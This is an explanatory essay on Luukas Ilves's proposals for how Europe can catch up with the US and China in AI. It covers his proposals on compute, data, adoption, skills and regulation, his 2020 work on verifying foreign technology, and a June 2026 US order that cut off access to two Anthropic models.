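# Luukas Ilves on AI, great-power competition and democratic states

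## Who Luukas Ilves is and the contest he writes about

Luukas Ilves (born in Munich in 1987) is an Estonian digital policy specialist. From 2022 to 2024 he was chief information officer of the Estonian government, responsible for its digital services, infrastructure and cyber security. He then became an adviser to Ukraine's deputy prime minister on AI and digital transformation. Much of his published work is about how governments should use AI. He has also written, less often and more briefly, about how Europe and other democracies should act while the United States and China lead in building AI.

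### From defence policy to digital government

Ilves's father, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, worked for Radio Free Europe in Munich, became Estonia's ambassador in Washington in 1993 and was president of Estonia from 2006 to 2016. According to *Luukas Ilves*, a profile in the Estonian-Canadian newspaper Eesti Elu, Luukas attended a German kindergarten and the German school in Washington. He moved to Tallinn at nine, and his two school years there were his only formal instruction in Estonian. He later graduated from Stanford and did his military service in an Estonian air defence battalion.

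Ilves came to technology more or less by accident. In *Luukas Kristjan Ilves, advisor to the deputy Prime Minister of Ukraine*, an interview for the magazine TechInformed, he told Pearce (2025) that he had studied political science and first worked in defence policy planning, a usual start for an international relations graduate. A few months in, the colleague responsible for cyber policy went on family leave and Ilves took over the portfolio. He still describes himself as a generalist who works with specialists. He thinks such generalists need a working grasp of the engineering. "You don't have to be a nuclear physicist to do nuclear weapons policy," he said, but they need to understand enough of the physics to decide intelligently.

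Ilves then spent almost ten years as an official, according to the Estonian Human Rights Centre's speaker profile, *Luukas Ilves*. He worked at the defence ministry, the Information System Authority (the Estonian agency that looks after state networks) and the European Commission, and spent four years as digital counsellor at Estonia's mission to the EU. Techritory's *Luukas Ilves*, the fullest of his published biographies, credits him with leading work on telecommunications, data and cyber security laws in the EU Council, where member governments negotiate legislation, when Estonia held its rotating presidency in the second half of 2017. He had therefore helped to make European digital law before he complained about European caution.

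He next became deputy director of the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, and chaired an expert group on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. He was already addressing great-power competition. The abstract of a talk from those years, on ITAPA's page *Luukas Ilves*, describes the following five years, which have now passed, as make or break for whether Europe could "keep up with the US and China". The talk was about the digital economy in general and proposed public remedies: secure digital identities, shared data, and cooperation in transport, health and energy.

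He went from the think tank to Guardtime, an Estonian company that sells cryptographic tools for proving that nobody has tampered with data. As head of strategy, he worked on digital sovereignty, cloud adoption and trustworthy AI, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Luukas Ilves*. The job is relevant to his 2020 proposal with Anna-Maria Osula that states keep control of foreign technology by verifying what it does, since verification was Guardtime's business.

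The Lisbon Council (2021) announced his appointment as government chief information officer on 16 December 2021, and he took up the post in January 2022, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Luukas Kristjan Ilves*. He plays down Estonia's digital government somewhat, telling Pearce that an average Fortune 500 company is probably better run than the Estonian state, which is "just better than other governments".

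He also admitted a mistake. Estonia had piloted AI since 2018, including a system that judged snow cover from cameras on intercity buses, and around 2018 or 2019 it set out a bold plan for AI assistants in government. Its developers built on the tools that existed before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The government took a while to notice how much more AI could do, and by then it had spent money on new systems that were already obsolete. Any government that commits early to one generation of AI runs this risk, and so does any European plan to catch up.

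His current posts are harder to establish than his past ones. V2 Security's *The Agentic State*, the programme entry for a Danish conference talk on 6 May 2026, calls him a current adviser to the Ukrainian government. The longer title, "adviser to the deputy prime minister", may be out of date, because Friends of Europe's *Building the agentic state* names Oleksandr Bornyakov as acting minister at the digital ministry that Ilves advised. An undated Techritory biography lists him as a non-resident fellow at the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn. The newest listing, in the International Bar Association (IBA) programme for a start-up conference in November 2026, places him at "The Agentic State, Tallinn". The Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Agentic State* describes this as a platform, founded in 2025, that helps public leaders use agentic AI, meaning AI systems that plan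 and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

### The texts that carry his views

Ilves's name appears on a good deal of material, and only some of it is safe evidence of what he himself thinks. He signed these pieces alone:

- "What if the EU Was Really Serious About AI?", an opinion article of 30 April 2025 for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. CEPA marks it as his personal view. It is his most direct statement on Europe's place behind the two leaders.
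- The e-Governance Academy's *Unlocking AI’s potential*, an undated article of roughly a thousand words on AI in public administration.
- "What It Takes to Build the Agentic State", an undated contribution to a collection on the future of statehood by Handa, Wang and colleagues, *Digital State Project*.

He shares the credit for these:

- The 2020 paper with Osula on technological sovereignty, a state's ability to control, or choose freely, the technology it depends on.
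- The white paper by Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), *The Agentic State*, version 1.0 of May 2025, on how agentic AI will change ten layers of government. Ilves was lead author, with three contributors, and the group presented the paper as a starting point for discussion.
- A successor of 9 October 2025, launched at the Tallinn Digital Summit. HaystackID's *The Agentic State* reports that it covers twelve functions of government and drew on more than twenty contributors, with Manuel Kilian of the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin as second lead author.
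- The slides of a joint talk with his father, Ilves and Ilves (2025), *What’s next?*, on government effectiveness and the agentic state.

Most of the rest are interviews. The one with Pearce prints his answers at length. A podcast write-up by Federico Plantera, the e-Governance Academy's *AI in government to drive prosperity and innovation*, needs more careful reading because it mixes quotation with paraphrase. For example, Plantera paraphrases Ilves as praising the EU's AI Act so long as it does not thwart innovation, but directly quotes his call for "international standards underlying differing national approaches".

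The same care applies to *The agentic state*, a 2026 article by Valeriya Ionan, a former Ukrainian deputy minister. It opens with the idea that the most advanced digital governments may be the least prepared for agentic AI. Ionan presents this as her own argument and notes that a conversation with Ilves informed the article. She credits the idea to him only in her follow-up for Friends of Europe.

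Luukas Ilves can also be confused with two other people who share his surname, and their opinions are not evidence of his. Toomas Ilves also comments on European technology on the same site. In CEPA's *Europe's Tech Challenge*, he says Europe is not currently competitive and blames the lack of a single capital market. Ieva Ilves, a former first lady of Estonia, also advises Ukraine's digital ministry, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ieva Ilves*.

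The few sources for Ilves's views in 2026 are mostly spoken. They are Ionan's podcast conversation, the Danish talk on digital resilience and strategic autonomy for Europe, and a half-hour IBA session titled "AI: sovereignty vs capability". The organisers of that session describe an "apparent trade-off" between controlling technology and getting the best of it, which is close to the theme of the 2020 paper. Ilves seems to have published no signed article this year, in English or Estonian. His considered view of the contest therefore has to be taken from texts from 2025 or earlier, which may be dated because the field changes a lot in a year and a half.

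### Compute, hyperscalers and open-weight models

Ilves expects policy makers to understand some of the engineering, and his readers need to understand some too. His argument relies mostly on three terms.

Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Once trained, the model still needs chips to handle every question or task. A country without its own compute therefore cannot build a leading model, and if a foreign supplier cuts off its access, it cannot keep running one built elsewhere at scale.

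Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, mostly American, that rent out computing power worldwide. Most organisations that use AI rent time on a hyperscaler's machines instead of buying chips, so their data and services are hosted by a company subject to another government's laws.

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can raise the price, change the model or end access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but it still needs compute to run, and its developer can decide not to release the next one.

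*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that population and army size now matter less as measures of power, while computing capacity and access to data matter more. In February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven system, which ran on Palantir's data software and Anthropic's Claude, helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours. In an earlier test, a Maven cell of 20 people matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that the United States had used in the 2003 Iraq war. Ukraine has more than 200 companies involved in making AI-powered drones, some of which can lock onto a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Most of these figures measure speed and volume, not how often the planners chose the right targets, but a defence ministry would still have reason to avoid being slower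 than its rivals.

The other answer is leverage. Späth writes that AI's supply chain (chips, energy, cloud capacity, data and talent) is full of chokepoints, with one or two suppliers at several stages, and that the states and firms that control these chokepoints use policy to deny competitors access. Clingendael's *How Europe Can Stop Renting Clouds and Build Its Own* names two weak points for the customer, the confidentiality of data and the continuity of service, since a foreign power might read what a ministry stores or have the service switched off.

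### Where the United States, China and Europe stand in late 2026

American companies build the strongest closed models, design the chips and own the largest cloud platforms. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models and are close behind overall. Open models have so far caught up with the frontier within months, which Späth calls the "rubber-band dynamic". He considers it the main reason the most advanced AI stays within reach of second-tier states.

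A European government can have a model near the frontier without building it, but the best one it can download is currently Chinese. It is also uncertain how long downloadable models will stay near the frontier. Späth thinks this depends on a contest between the firms that want to protect their best models and the rivals who try to reproduce them at lower cost.

Europe's position is weak at nearly every stage. Schaefer (2026), in *How the EU became a digital colony*, writes that Europe has a marginal share of the world's AI computing power and that its models trail the frontier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70% of the European cloud market by early 2026, according to TNW's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one*, and Europe's publicly backed supercomputers run on chips from the American firms Nvidia and AMD.

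European investment also flows to the United States. The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* reports that EU-based private equity and venture capital firms put $6.8 billion into AI companies at home in 2025 and $6.21 billion into American ones, or about 91 cents for every dollar that stayed. These figures exclude the big American companies' own spending, so they show where European investors expect returns rather than the full gap between the two sides. Microsoft and Nscale are building a very large AI campus at Sines in Portugal, and analysts cited by The Loop expect that Europe's first sites of this size will probably be neither EU-funded nor EU-owned.

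Politics has made this more urgent. Schaefer ties the change of mood to Donald Trump's push to acquire Greenland, which led European politicians to see a long-standing commercial habit as a strategic liability. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented a Technological Sovereignty Package to reduce reliance on foreign technology, though RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* asks whether the Commission's resolve will last. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, groups the players into the United States, China, the EU and the "middle powers", states with real economic or technical weight that cannot individually match the United States or China. It judges the whole field to be in flux.

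Ilves and Späth disagree about how Europe should respond. Späth holds that there are two races. The United States and China compete for first place, while everyone else can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without a frontier model of their own. Späth thinks these other countries waste effort by chasing one and should instead choose suppliers, spread the risk and bargain over terms. The subtitle of Ilves's CEPA article starts from Europe's wish to catch up with the two leaders and criticizes only Europe's timidity.

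When Ilves wrote for the e-Governance Academy that "no country's lead is insurmountable", he was writing about governments that use generative AI. A ministry can close that kind of gap with borrowed models. Whether Europe can close the gap in building them is a much harder question, so the line doesn't settle the disagreement in his favour. Späth's case is also about single states, and it applies less strongly to a union of 27 that could pool its money and demand if its members agreed to.

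## How he would close Europe's gap with the United States and China

Ilves thinks Europe can catch up with the two leaders. His CEPA article ends by saying Europe has "the talent, market and even financial heft" to do so if it aims high. He was responding to the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), which had come out three weeks earlier and has five pillars: infrastructure, data, adoption, skills and regulation. For each pillar, he lists what Brussels would do if it were serious. He also calls more briefly for bringing American cloud companies under European rules, favouring open source, leading a coalition of countries and funding military AI research. Most proposals get a sentence or two, and he expects people to dispute their merits, so they are closer to a list of directions than to worked-out policies.

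### Infrastructure

The Commission planned two kinds of computing site. AI Factories are supercomputers adapted for AI and open to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The most powerful have up to 25,000 advanced processors. Gigafactories would each have more than 100,000 such processors, for training frontier models. The Commission also wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, largely by making permits easier to get.

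Ilves objects that the gigafactory money "barely registers" against the trillion-dollar spending under way in the United States and China. He would redirect it to commercial compute providers, through long-term contracts or subsidised demand. A company that builds a data centre has to raise the money before it has customers. If a government commits to buying capacity for several years, lenders can count on that income, so a modest public commitment can support a much larger private investment. The government risks paying for capacity it doesn't need or for outdated chips. Estonia's early spending on AI assistants went wrong in much the same way.

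He wants these contracts to bring the tripling forward from 2032 to 2028. Europe's capacity would then have to grow by about 44% a year from 2025, rather than about 17%. At the slower rate, Europe would have about 1.6 times its 2025 capacity in 2028, so he is asking for almost twice as much by that date.

Contracts alone probably could not deliver this. Ilves doesn't mention permits, but the European Commission wrote that permits and environmental approvals for a data centre often take more than 48 months. A developer who applied on the day his article appeared could still be waiting in spring 2029.

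His budget figures also need correcting. He puts the spending on supercomputer clusters at €2 billion, but the Commission's figure for supercomputers and AI Factories is €10 billion over 2021–2027. He may have counted only part of the programme, since *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, gives €2.1 billion for the first seven AI Factories. His €20 billion for gigafactories matches the Commission's number, but that is the total investment the Commission hoped to "mobilise", much of it private. The tripling of data-centre capacity was a separate goal with its own planned law. Brussels therefore had far less gigafactory money to redirect than he implies. This supports his complaint about scale but weakens his proposal to redirect the money, and he never names a larger total.

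No gigafactory exists yet. The Commission planned to open the official call in late 2025 but opened it on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites instead of five. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports a hoped-for total of about €30 billion, of which the EU and its member states would pay €10 billion. But according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion and expects member states to match it. Any further EU money depends on the next long-term budget.

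The timetable has slipped again since July. Bids had been due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists deadlines of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, says winners have up to 18 months from signing to start operating. A consortium that signs in spring 2027 would have until autumn 2028, so the mid-2028 goal reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) looks hard to meet.

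The funding method, however, has moved towards what Ilves wanted. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, describes the public money as an "anchor customer". In its guidance for bidders, it offers either capital up front or purchase payments spread over five years. In both cases, the EU and member states receive a share of the computing capacity in return. The purchase payments are close to the long-term contract he wanted, except that the money still goes to gigafactories.

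### Data

The Commission promised a strategy to make more data available, along with "Data Labs" inside the AI Factories to pool data from sectors such as health and energy. Ilves thinks European privacy law is the bigger obstacle. He writes that American developers can use data from social media, online shopping and cloud services with few restrictions, and that China set up a National Data Bureau in 2023 and has been building markets for data.

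He would make two changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The first would create a safe harbour for clearly anonymised datasets of high public value, protecting organisations from penalties if they meet stated conditions. The GDPR already excludes truly anonymous data, so this would mainly give certainty to organisations that fear a regulator might later judge their anonymisation inadequate. The second, more consequential change would speed up processing on the ground of "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use personal data without consent when its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. He doesn't say what safeguards would remain.

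His other data proposals need little or no new privacy law. He wants Brussels to enforce existing rules on opening public datasets, give grants or tax credits to organisations that share good data, and publish a map of every significant dataset in Europe with its legal status and a contact.

Csernatoni thinks critics of the GDPR may overstate its drawbacks. She argues that strict data protection makes people more willing to share good data and pushes companies towards techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model across many sites without moving the data. Neither she nor Ilves measures how much useful data European developers lose.

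### Adoption

Ilves writes that AI is core to the business of 13% of European companies, 49% of American ones and 83% of Chinese ones. He doesn't name any surveys, but each number closely matches a published one. The European figure is almost certainly the official EU figure of 13.5% for 2024, which the European Commission quotes. The American figure probably comes from a survey by the consultancy PwC, and the Chinese one from *Global Market Research*, a study that the software company SAS commissioned.

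| Region | Ilves's figure | Whom the survey covered | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 13% | Firms with at least ten employees | Use of any AI technology |
| United States | 49% | 78 chief information officers, in September 2024 | AI "fully integrated" into core business strategy |
| China | 83% | Decision makers in organisations with at least 500 staff | Use of generative AI |

These figures measure different things. Only the American one measures whether AI is core to a business. A twelve-person European firm that uses one AI tool counts towards the 13%, while the other two surveys leave out most small firms.

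SAS asked the same questions everywhere, which allows a fairer comparison. On the measure that produced China's 83%, the United States scored 65%. The United States led on full implementation, with 24% compared with 19% in China and 7% in both of the survey's European regions. By that measure, Europe trails the United States by roughly three to one, not far from the ratio in Ilves's numbers, but China's large lead over the United States disappears.

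The Commission planned to speed up AI adoption through a sector-by-sector strategy, advice centres for smaller firms and talks with industry about suitable targets. Ilves considers strategies, hubs and pilots too slow and would set numerical targets immediately. He wants AI to read 90% of cancer screenings and half of farms to have real-time crop analytics by 2030, and a quarter of urban traffic lights to adapt to traffic by 2027. He does not give starting levels, so it is hard to tell how ambitious these targets are.

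He would also make outcome-based contracts the default for public purchases above €5 million. A hospital, for example, would pay for a 20% cut in waiting times rather than for the delivery of specified software. This would let newer AI companies compete on results. But suppliers would carry more of the risk, which is harder for a start-up than for a large contractor. The two sides would also have to agree on how much of any improvement the software had caused. The missions don't follow the same principle, since a health service could have AI read 90% of its scans without finding any more cancers.

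European adoption of AI has risen quickly since he wrote. Digital Watch's *AI use grows among EU enterprises in 2025* reports that one in five firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, and data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, gives 7.7% for 2021. Other surveys give very different figures. Amazon says 54% of European businesses use AI, though it adds that advanced use among them has barely grown. Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026) attributes such differences to how researchers define adoption and how and when they ask about it, and treats the official figures as the reliable basis. By those figures, adoption would have to rise about 11 percentage points a year from 2025 to meet the EU's target of 75% by 2030, compared with a rise of 6.5 points in the latest year.

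### Skills

The Commission proposed an AI Skills Academy, fellowships, apprenticeships and easier routes for foreign researchers. Ilves thinks this won't stop what he calls a talent haemorrhage to Silicon Valley. The loss may be smaller than that phrase suggests. Csernatoni, in *Impact of AI Adoption and Innovation on EU Global Competitiveness*, estimates that about 12% of the EU's AI PhDs move to the United States within five years. This could still do great damage if the strongest researchers leave.

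His main remedy is 1,000 AI chairs, funded for ten years, to bring senior researchers back from the United States. He gives no cost estimate, but at an assumed €500,000 a year for each chair and a small team, the programme would cost €5 billion over the ten years. He would also reserve 10–20% of Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, for AI-rich joint degrees in subjects such as medicine, law and energy, and publish yearly figures on graduates, salaries and migration for every country.

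The largest sum is for retraining. Ilves would redirect 5–10% (€7–14 billion) of what he describes as a €140 billion European social spending programme. He doesn't say what period the €140 billion covers. If it covers the whole EU budget cycle from 2021 to 2027, retraining would get an average of €1–2 billion a year, and more than half of the cycle had passed when he wrote. The money would also have to come from existing training and social projects, and he doesn't say which ones should lose funding.

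### Regulation and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to the risk of each use. In April 2025 the Commission offered companies a help desk to explain the law and wanted to gain experience with the rules before considering new ones. Ilves said, correctly at the time, that this did not simplify the law itself.

He asked for three amendments. The first would change how the Act's risk tiers apply to business software, so that low-risk uses would pass with minimal obligations and high-risk uses would face a 30-day audit based on pre-certified templates. The second, "passporting", would let a company deal with one national authority, whose decision would apply across the EU. The third would exempt a whitelist of mature, low-risk applications, such as route planning for public transport and visual inspection in factories.

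The first and third would change less than they seem to. The Act already leaves most systems free of heavy obligations, as Csernatoni notes. A whitelist would add certainty, since a company would no longer have to work out for itself which tier it falls into.

The Commission changed course within months, and in November 2025 it proposed amendments to its digital laws. The part on AI, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus mainly delays existing rules, but it also eases requirements for some businesses and adds prohibitions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many duties for high-risk AI systems, due to start in 2026 and 2027, now start in 2027 and 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against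 treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

Ilves has got part of what he asked for:

- **One decision across the EU:** partly met, by a different route. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including artificial intelligence authority governance* (2026) reports that the Omnibus clarifies where the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power to supervise. A company in that group has a single supervisor, but in Brussels. A national approval still doesn't work as a passport.
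- **A whitelist:** not met as such. The nearest thing is a set of draft Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which Paul Weiss (2026) describes.
- **30-day audits:** apparently not met. Companies got more time to comply instead of a faster check.
- **New privacy rules:** barely touched by this law. It widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which is much narrower than the safe harbour he wanted.

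### Would deregulation help?

Csernatoni's Carnegie paper came out three weeks after Ilves's article. She does not name him, but she argues against the direction he favours. She writes that rules give the public some control over powerful companies and state surveillance, and that the EU would lose this control by cutting the rules in a hurry. Her main example is the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. The AI Act governs whether a system may enter the market, while the directive would have helped people after a system had harmed them, by sparing them from having to prove exactly how the AI caused the damage.

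She also worries about the EU's influence abroad. Other countries have often copied EU rules because companies want access to its market, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. If the EU drops its rules under pressure, she expects its standards to influence other countries less.

Her third argument is that underinvestment, fragmented markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure hold Europe back more than regulation does. She reports that AI companies in the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States.

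Ilves's text supports a reasonable reply to the third argument. Four of his five pillars are mostly about money, data, purchasing and people, and passporting is meant to reduce the fragmentation that Csernatoni criticises. He would also keep audits for high-risk systems. She accepts that simpler and more uniform rules can help, and that a reputation for strictness puts off founders and investors whether or not Europe deserves it. Their views on industrial policy are closer than their headlines suggest.

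He offers much less on oversight. He mentions the withdrawal of the liability directive without discussing who would compensate the people it was meant to protect. He doesn't explain how an auditor could properly examine a complex system in 30 days, or what would stop companies from applying to the most lenient of 27 national authorities. He also doesn't address the Brussels effect, although he wants Europe to lead other countries in building "open, rules-based AI". That would be harder if those countries doubted Europe's commitment to its own rules.

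The adoption figures support Csernatoni's view of what holds Europe back, at least for companies that use AI. Digital Watch reports that 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, against 5.2% in the lowest-ranked member state. Firms in both countries are subject to the same AI Act and GDPR, so EU law cannot explain the eightfold difference, though national enforcement might account for some of it. The figures are weaker evidence about companies that build frontier models, which need far more data and capital and face different parts of the AI Act.

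## Dependence on American technology and cooperation among democracies

Even if the EU took all of Ilves's advice on catching up, European governments would rely on American cloud services and AI models for years. He has proposed two ways to make this reliance safer. In 2020 he and Anna-Maria Osula, a colleague at Guardtime, wanted states to verify what foreign technology does. In 2025 he wanted Europe to bring American cloud companies under its rules, favour open source and build AI with other democracies. An American order took two leading AI models offline for 18 days in June 2026, and it is a hard test of both proposals.

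### The technological sovereignty dilemma

In *The Technological Sovereignty Dilemma*, Ilves and Osula (2020) start from the observation that the technology governments buy can now change after purchase. An inspector could once certify a device and expect it to keep working the same way, but software now runs cars, factories and power grids, and the manufacturer can rewrite it overnight. Companies also rent out services where they used to sell products, so customers stay tied to a supplier who keeps changing the service. A few of these companies serve most of the world, and they must obey the government of the country where they are headquartered. That government could use them to reach other countries' infrastructure and data.

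States usually respond by trying to take control. They subsidise domestic companies, restrict foreign ones or require them to store data inside the country. Ilves and Osula think this costs too much. They cite studies estimating that current and proposed data localisation rules alone would cost 1% of global GDP, and they expect an even bigger loss from slower adoption of technology. The digital industry makes up only 4–8% of most economies, and the larger gains come when the rest of the economy uses its products. A state therefore has to choose between keeping control and letting its other industries use the best foreign tools.

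Their clearest example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The manufacturer of a 5G network has to update and manage it constantly, so inspecting the equipment before installation gives little assurance that it will stay secure. The US government decided that it could never rule out Chinese interference and banned Huawei from American networks. That left effectively two suppliers. Replacing older Huawei equipment would cost European operators billions of euros.

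They are more pessimistic about AI. They accept that building sovereign systems and excluding American or Chinese ones "may be the only reliable way" to resolve every concern about trust, but they think this could slow a country's progress by years.

### Verifying a foreign cloud

Their solution is "autonomy by design", in which a state keeps control of foreign technology by continuously checking what that technology does. This relies on three functions.

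To protect the integrity of data and processes, the system logs every step it takes and produces cryptographic proof of the log. A common method is to compute a short fingerprint of each file or entry. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so anyone who holds the original fingerprint can detect tampering.

The second is automated testing, for services that cannot supply such proof. Human testers are expensive, and a single update can make their findings obsolete. Ilves and Osula estimate that a regular penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, costs $15,000–30,000. They want software to test each update in a virtual environment before release.

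The third is transparency, which lets regulators and national cyber security centres check the evidence themselves rather than trust the supplier or its auditor.

Suppose a health ministry keeps patient records on an American company's cloud. The ministry and the company agree which software will run, where the records will be stored and who may open them. If one of the company's engineers opens a file without permission, the ministry gets an alert and the system can lock the account. The same happens if the company hands records to American investigators under the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets them demand data from American companies wherever it is stored. Each update is tested before it reaches the records, and the national cyber security centre can inspect the log.

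The ministry would have much more control than most cloud customers, but that control would have gaps. A log that nobody has altered may still be missing events, and the company still runs the underlying machines. An alert may also come too late to stop someone copying a file. The ministry can use fingerprints to confirm that the supplier is running the same version of an AI model as yesterday, but not to predict how that version will respond to a new request.

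Verification also cannot keep the service running. Ilves and Osula concede in a footnote that such measures are "silent on the question of reliability" and do not reduce the industrial costs of long-term dependence on foreign suppliers. Their proposals address a ministry's worries about spying fairly well, but a ministry worried about losing the service needs a second supplier, or copies of its data and software that it can run elsewhere.

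The proposal also suited their employer, Guardtime. The company announced that the paper was not about any specific product, but that Guardtime's work on cloud, 5G and AI security had inspired the authors. They asked governments to specify what a system must prove and not to mandate blockchain or AI. But the two Guardtime employees also wrote that the tools already existed and that governments and companies only had to adopt them.

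They questioned whether costly projects such as Gaia-X, a Franco-German plan for European cloud infrastructure, would get more organisations to use the cloud. A later article in Eesti Elu supports their doubts, describing Gaia-X as fragmented between countries and little used despite substantial investment.

### Three proposals from 2025

By the time of his CEPA article, Ilves had moved from checking foreign technology to bargaining over it. He wanted to "Europeanize" the American hyperscalers by giving them full access to the European market if they stored data in Europe, did research there and followed EU security rules. He would also protect this access from trade retaliation, which presumably means that Brussels would not target these companies in a tariff dispute. Europe would keep the best tools and gain data centres, engineers and know-how on its own territory.

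Localisation is a surprising condition for him to set, since he and Osula had listed it among the costly measures. Rewarding companies that localise is gentler than banning those that don't, but it has the same kind of costs. He and Osula also explained in their 2020 paper that localisation protects less than it seems to, because the CLOUD Act applies wherever the data is.

His second proposal is a stronger EU mandate for open source, with more funding. He argues that open collaboration produces better and cheaper models with less lock-in, and that this approach suits a challenger. China has used it against the United States, and he cites the surprise success of DeepSeek as an example. Open source would also reduce dependence, since nobody can take back a model once it has been downloaded.

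The third is a "rest of the world" coalition to build open, rules-based AI. Ilves lists the UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and "many other partners". The members would invest and build together, so each could draw on more money, researchers and suppliers than it has at home. Some, such as South Korea, would contribute a lot. According to figures cited by the Oxford Internet Institute, South Korea spends 4.9% of GDP on research and development, compared with about 2.2% in the EU. But Ilves describes the coalition in only a few lines and doesn't propose a budget, institution or first project.

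### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreigners access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The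 company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models online.

Lutnick did not explain the security concern in his letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese open-weight family, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

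Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved entities from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations but was still working with the government on access for international partners.

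The cut-off affected the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how the EU had to negotiate with the White House to get access back. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

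The Commerce Department probably did not have the power to do this. American export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, even one in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that using a chatbot hardly fits, because the user gets answers to prompts but never sees the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the same rules don't count sharing compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can laboriously work out its source code.

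For Europe, the legal theory may matter more than the 18 days. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. If the department has changed its view, it could restrict many other AI products that run in the cloud. It could also act quickly. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to.

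Ilves seems not to have commented publicly on any of this. CEPA's author page lists nothing by him after April 2025.

### How his proposals hold up

Verification would not have kept either model available, because it would not have changed who had the power to decide. The episode also shows how hard it is to test AI thoroughly. The American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, yet within three days of its release the American government was acting on a bypass that someone else had found. Anthropic and the Commerce Department then interpreted the finding differently. Better tests might have narrowed that disagreement.

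The hyperscaler proposal also does badly, because the order applied to people and organisations wherever their data was. A European ministry that used Fable 5 through a data centre in Frankfurt would have lost it, and Anthropic had to restore access on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Europeans working at an American company's European laboratory would have counted as foreign nationals. Ilves's bargain is between the EU and the companies, so it does not include the US government, which cut off access.

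Bringing in the US government could repair the bargain. Washington could, for example, grant allied ministries and critical services a standing exemption, much as Lutnick exempted a list of entities on 26 June. Ilves doesn't suggest this, and his promise to keep cloud companies out of trade disputes might even make an exemption harder to get, since access to the EU market is one of the few things Brussels can threaten to withhold.

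Open source does better, since a ministry running a downloaded model on its own machines would have been unaffected on 12 June. But Anthropic's older models also stayed online, so foreigners lost the extra capability of the newest models, which open models could not have fully replaced because they are usually some months behind. The loss is most serious in cyber security, where a defender may face an attacker with a better model. The Kimi result, from a narrow test, suggests that the gap between open models and the newest ones can be small on routine work.

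The best downloadable models come from China, so using open-source models, as Ilves prefers, would reduce Europe's dependence much more if Europe or its partners trained strong ones themselves. That would be an obvious job for his coalition.

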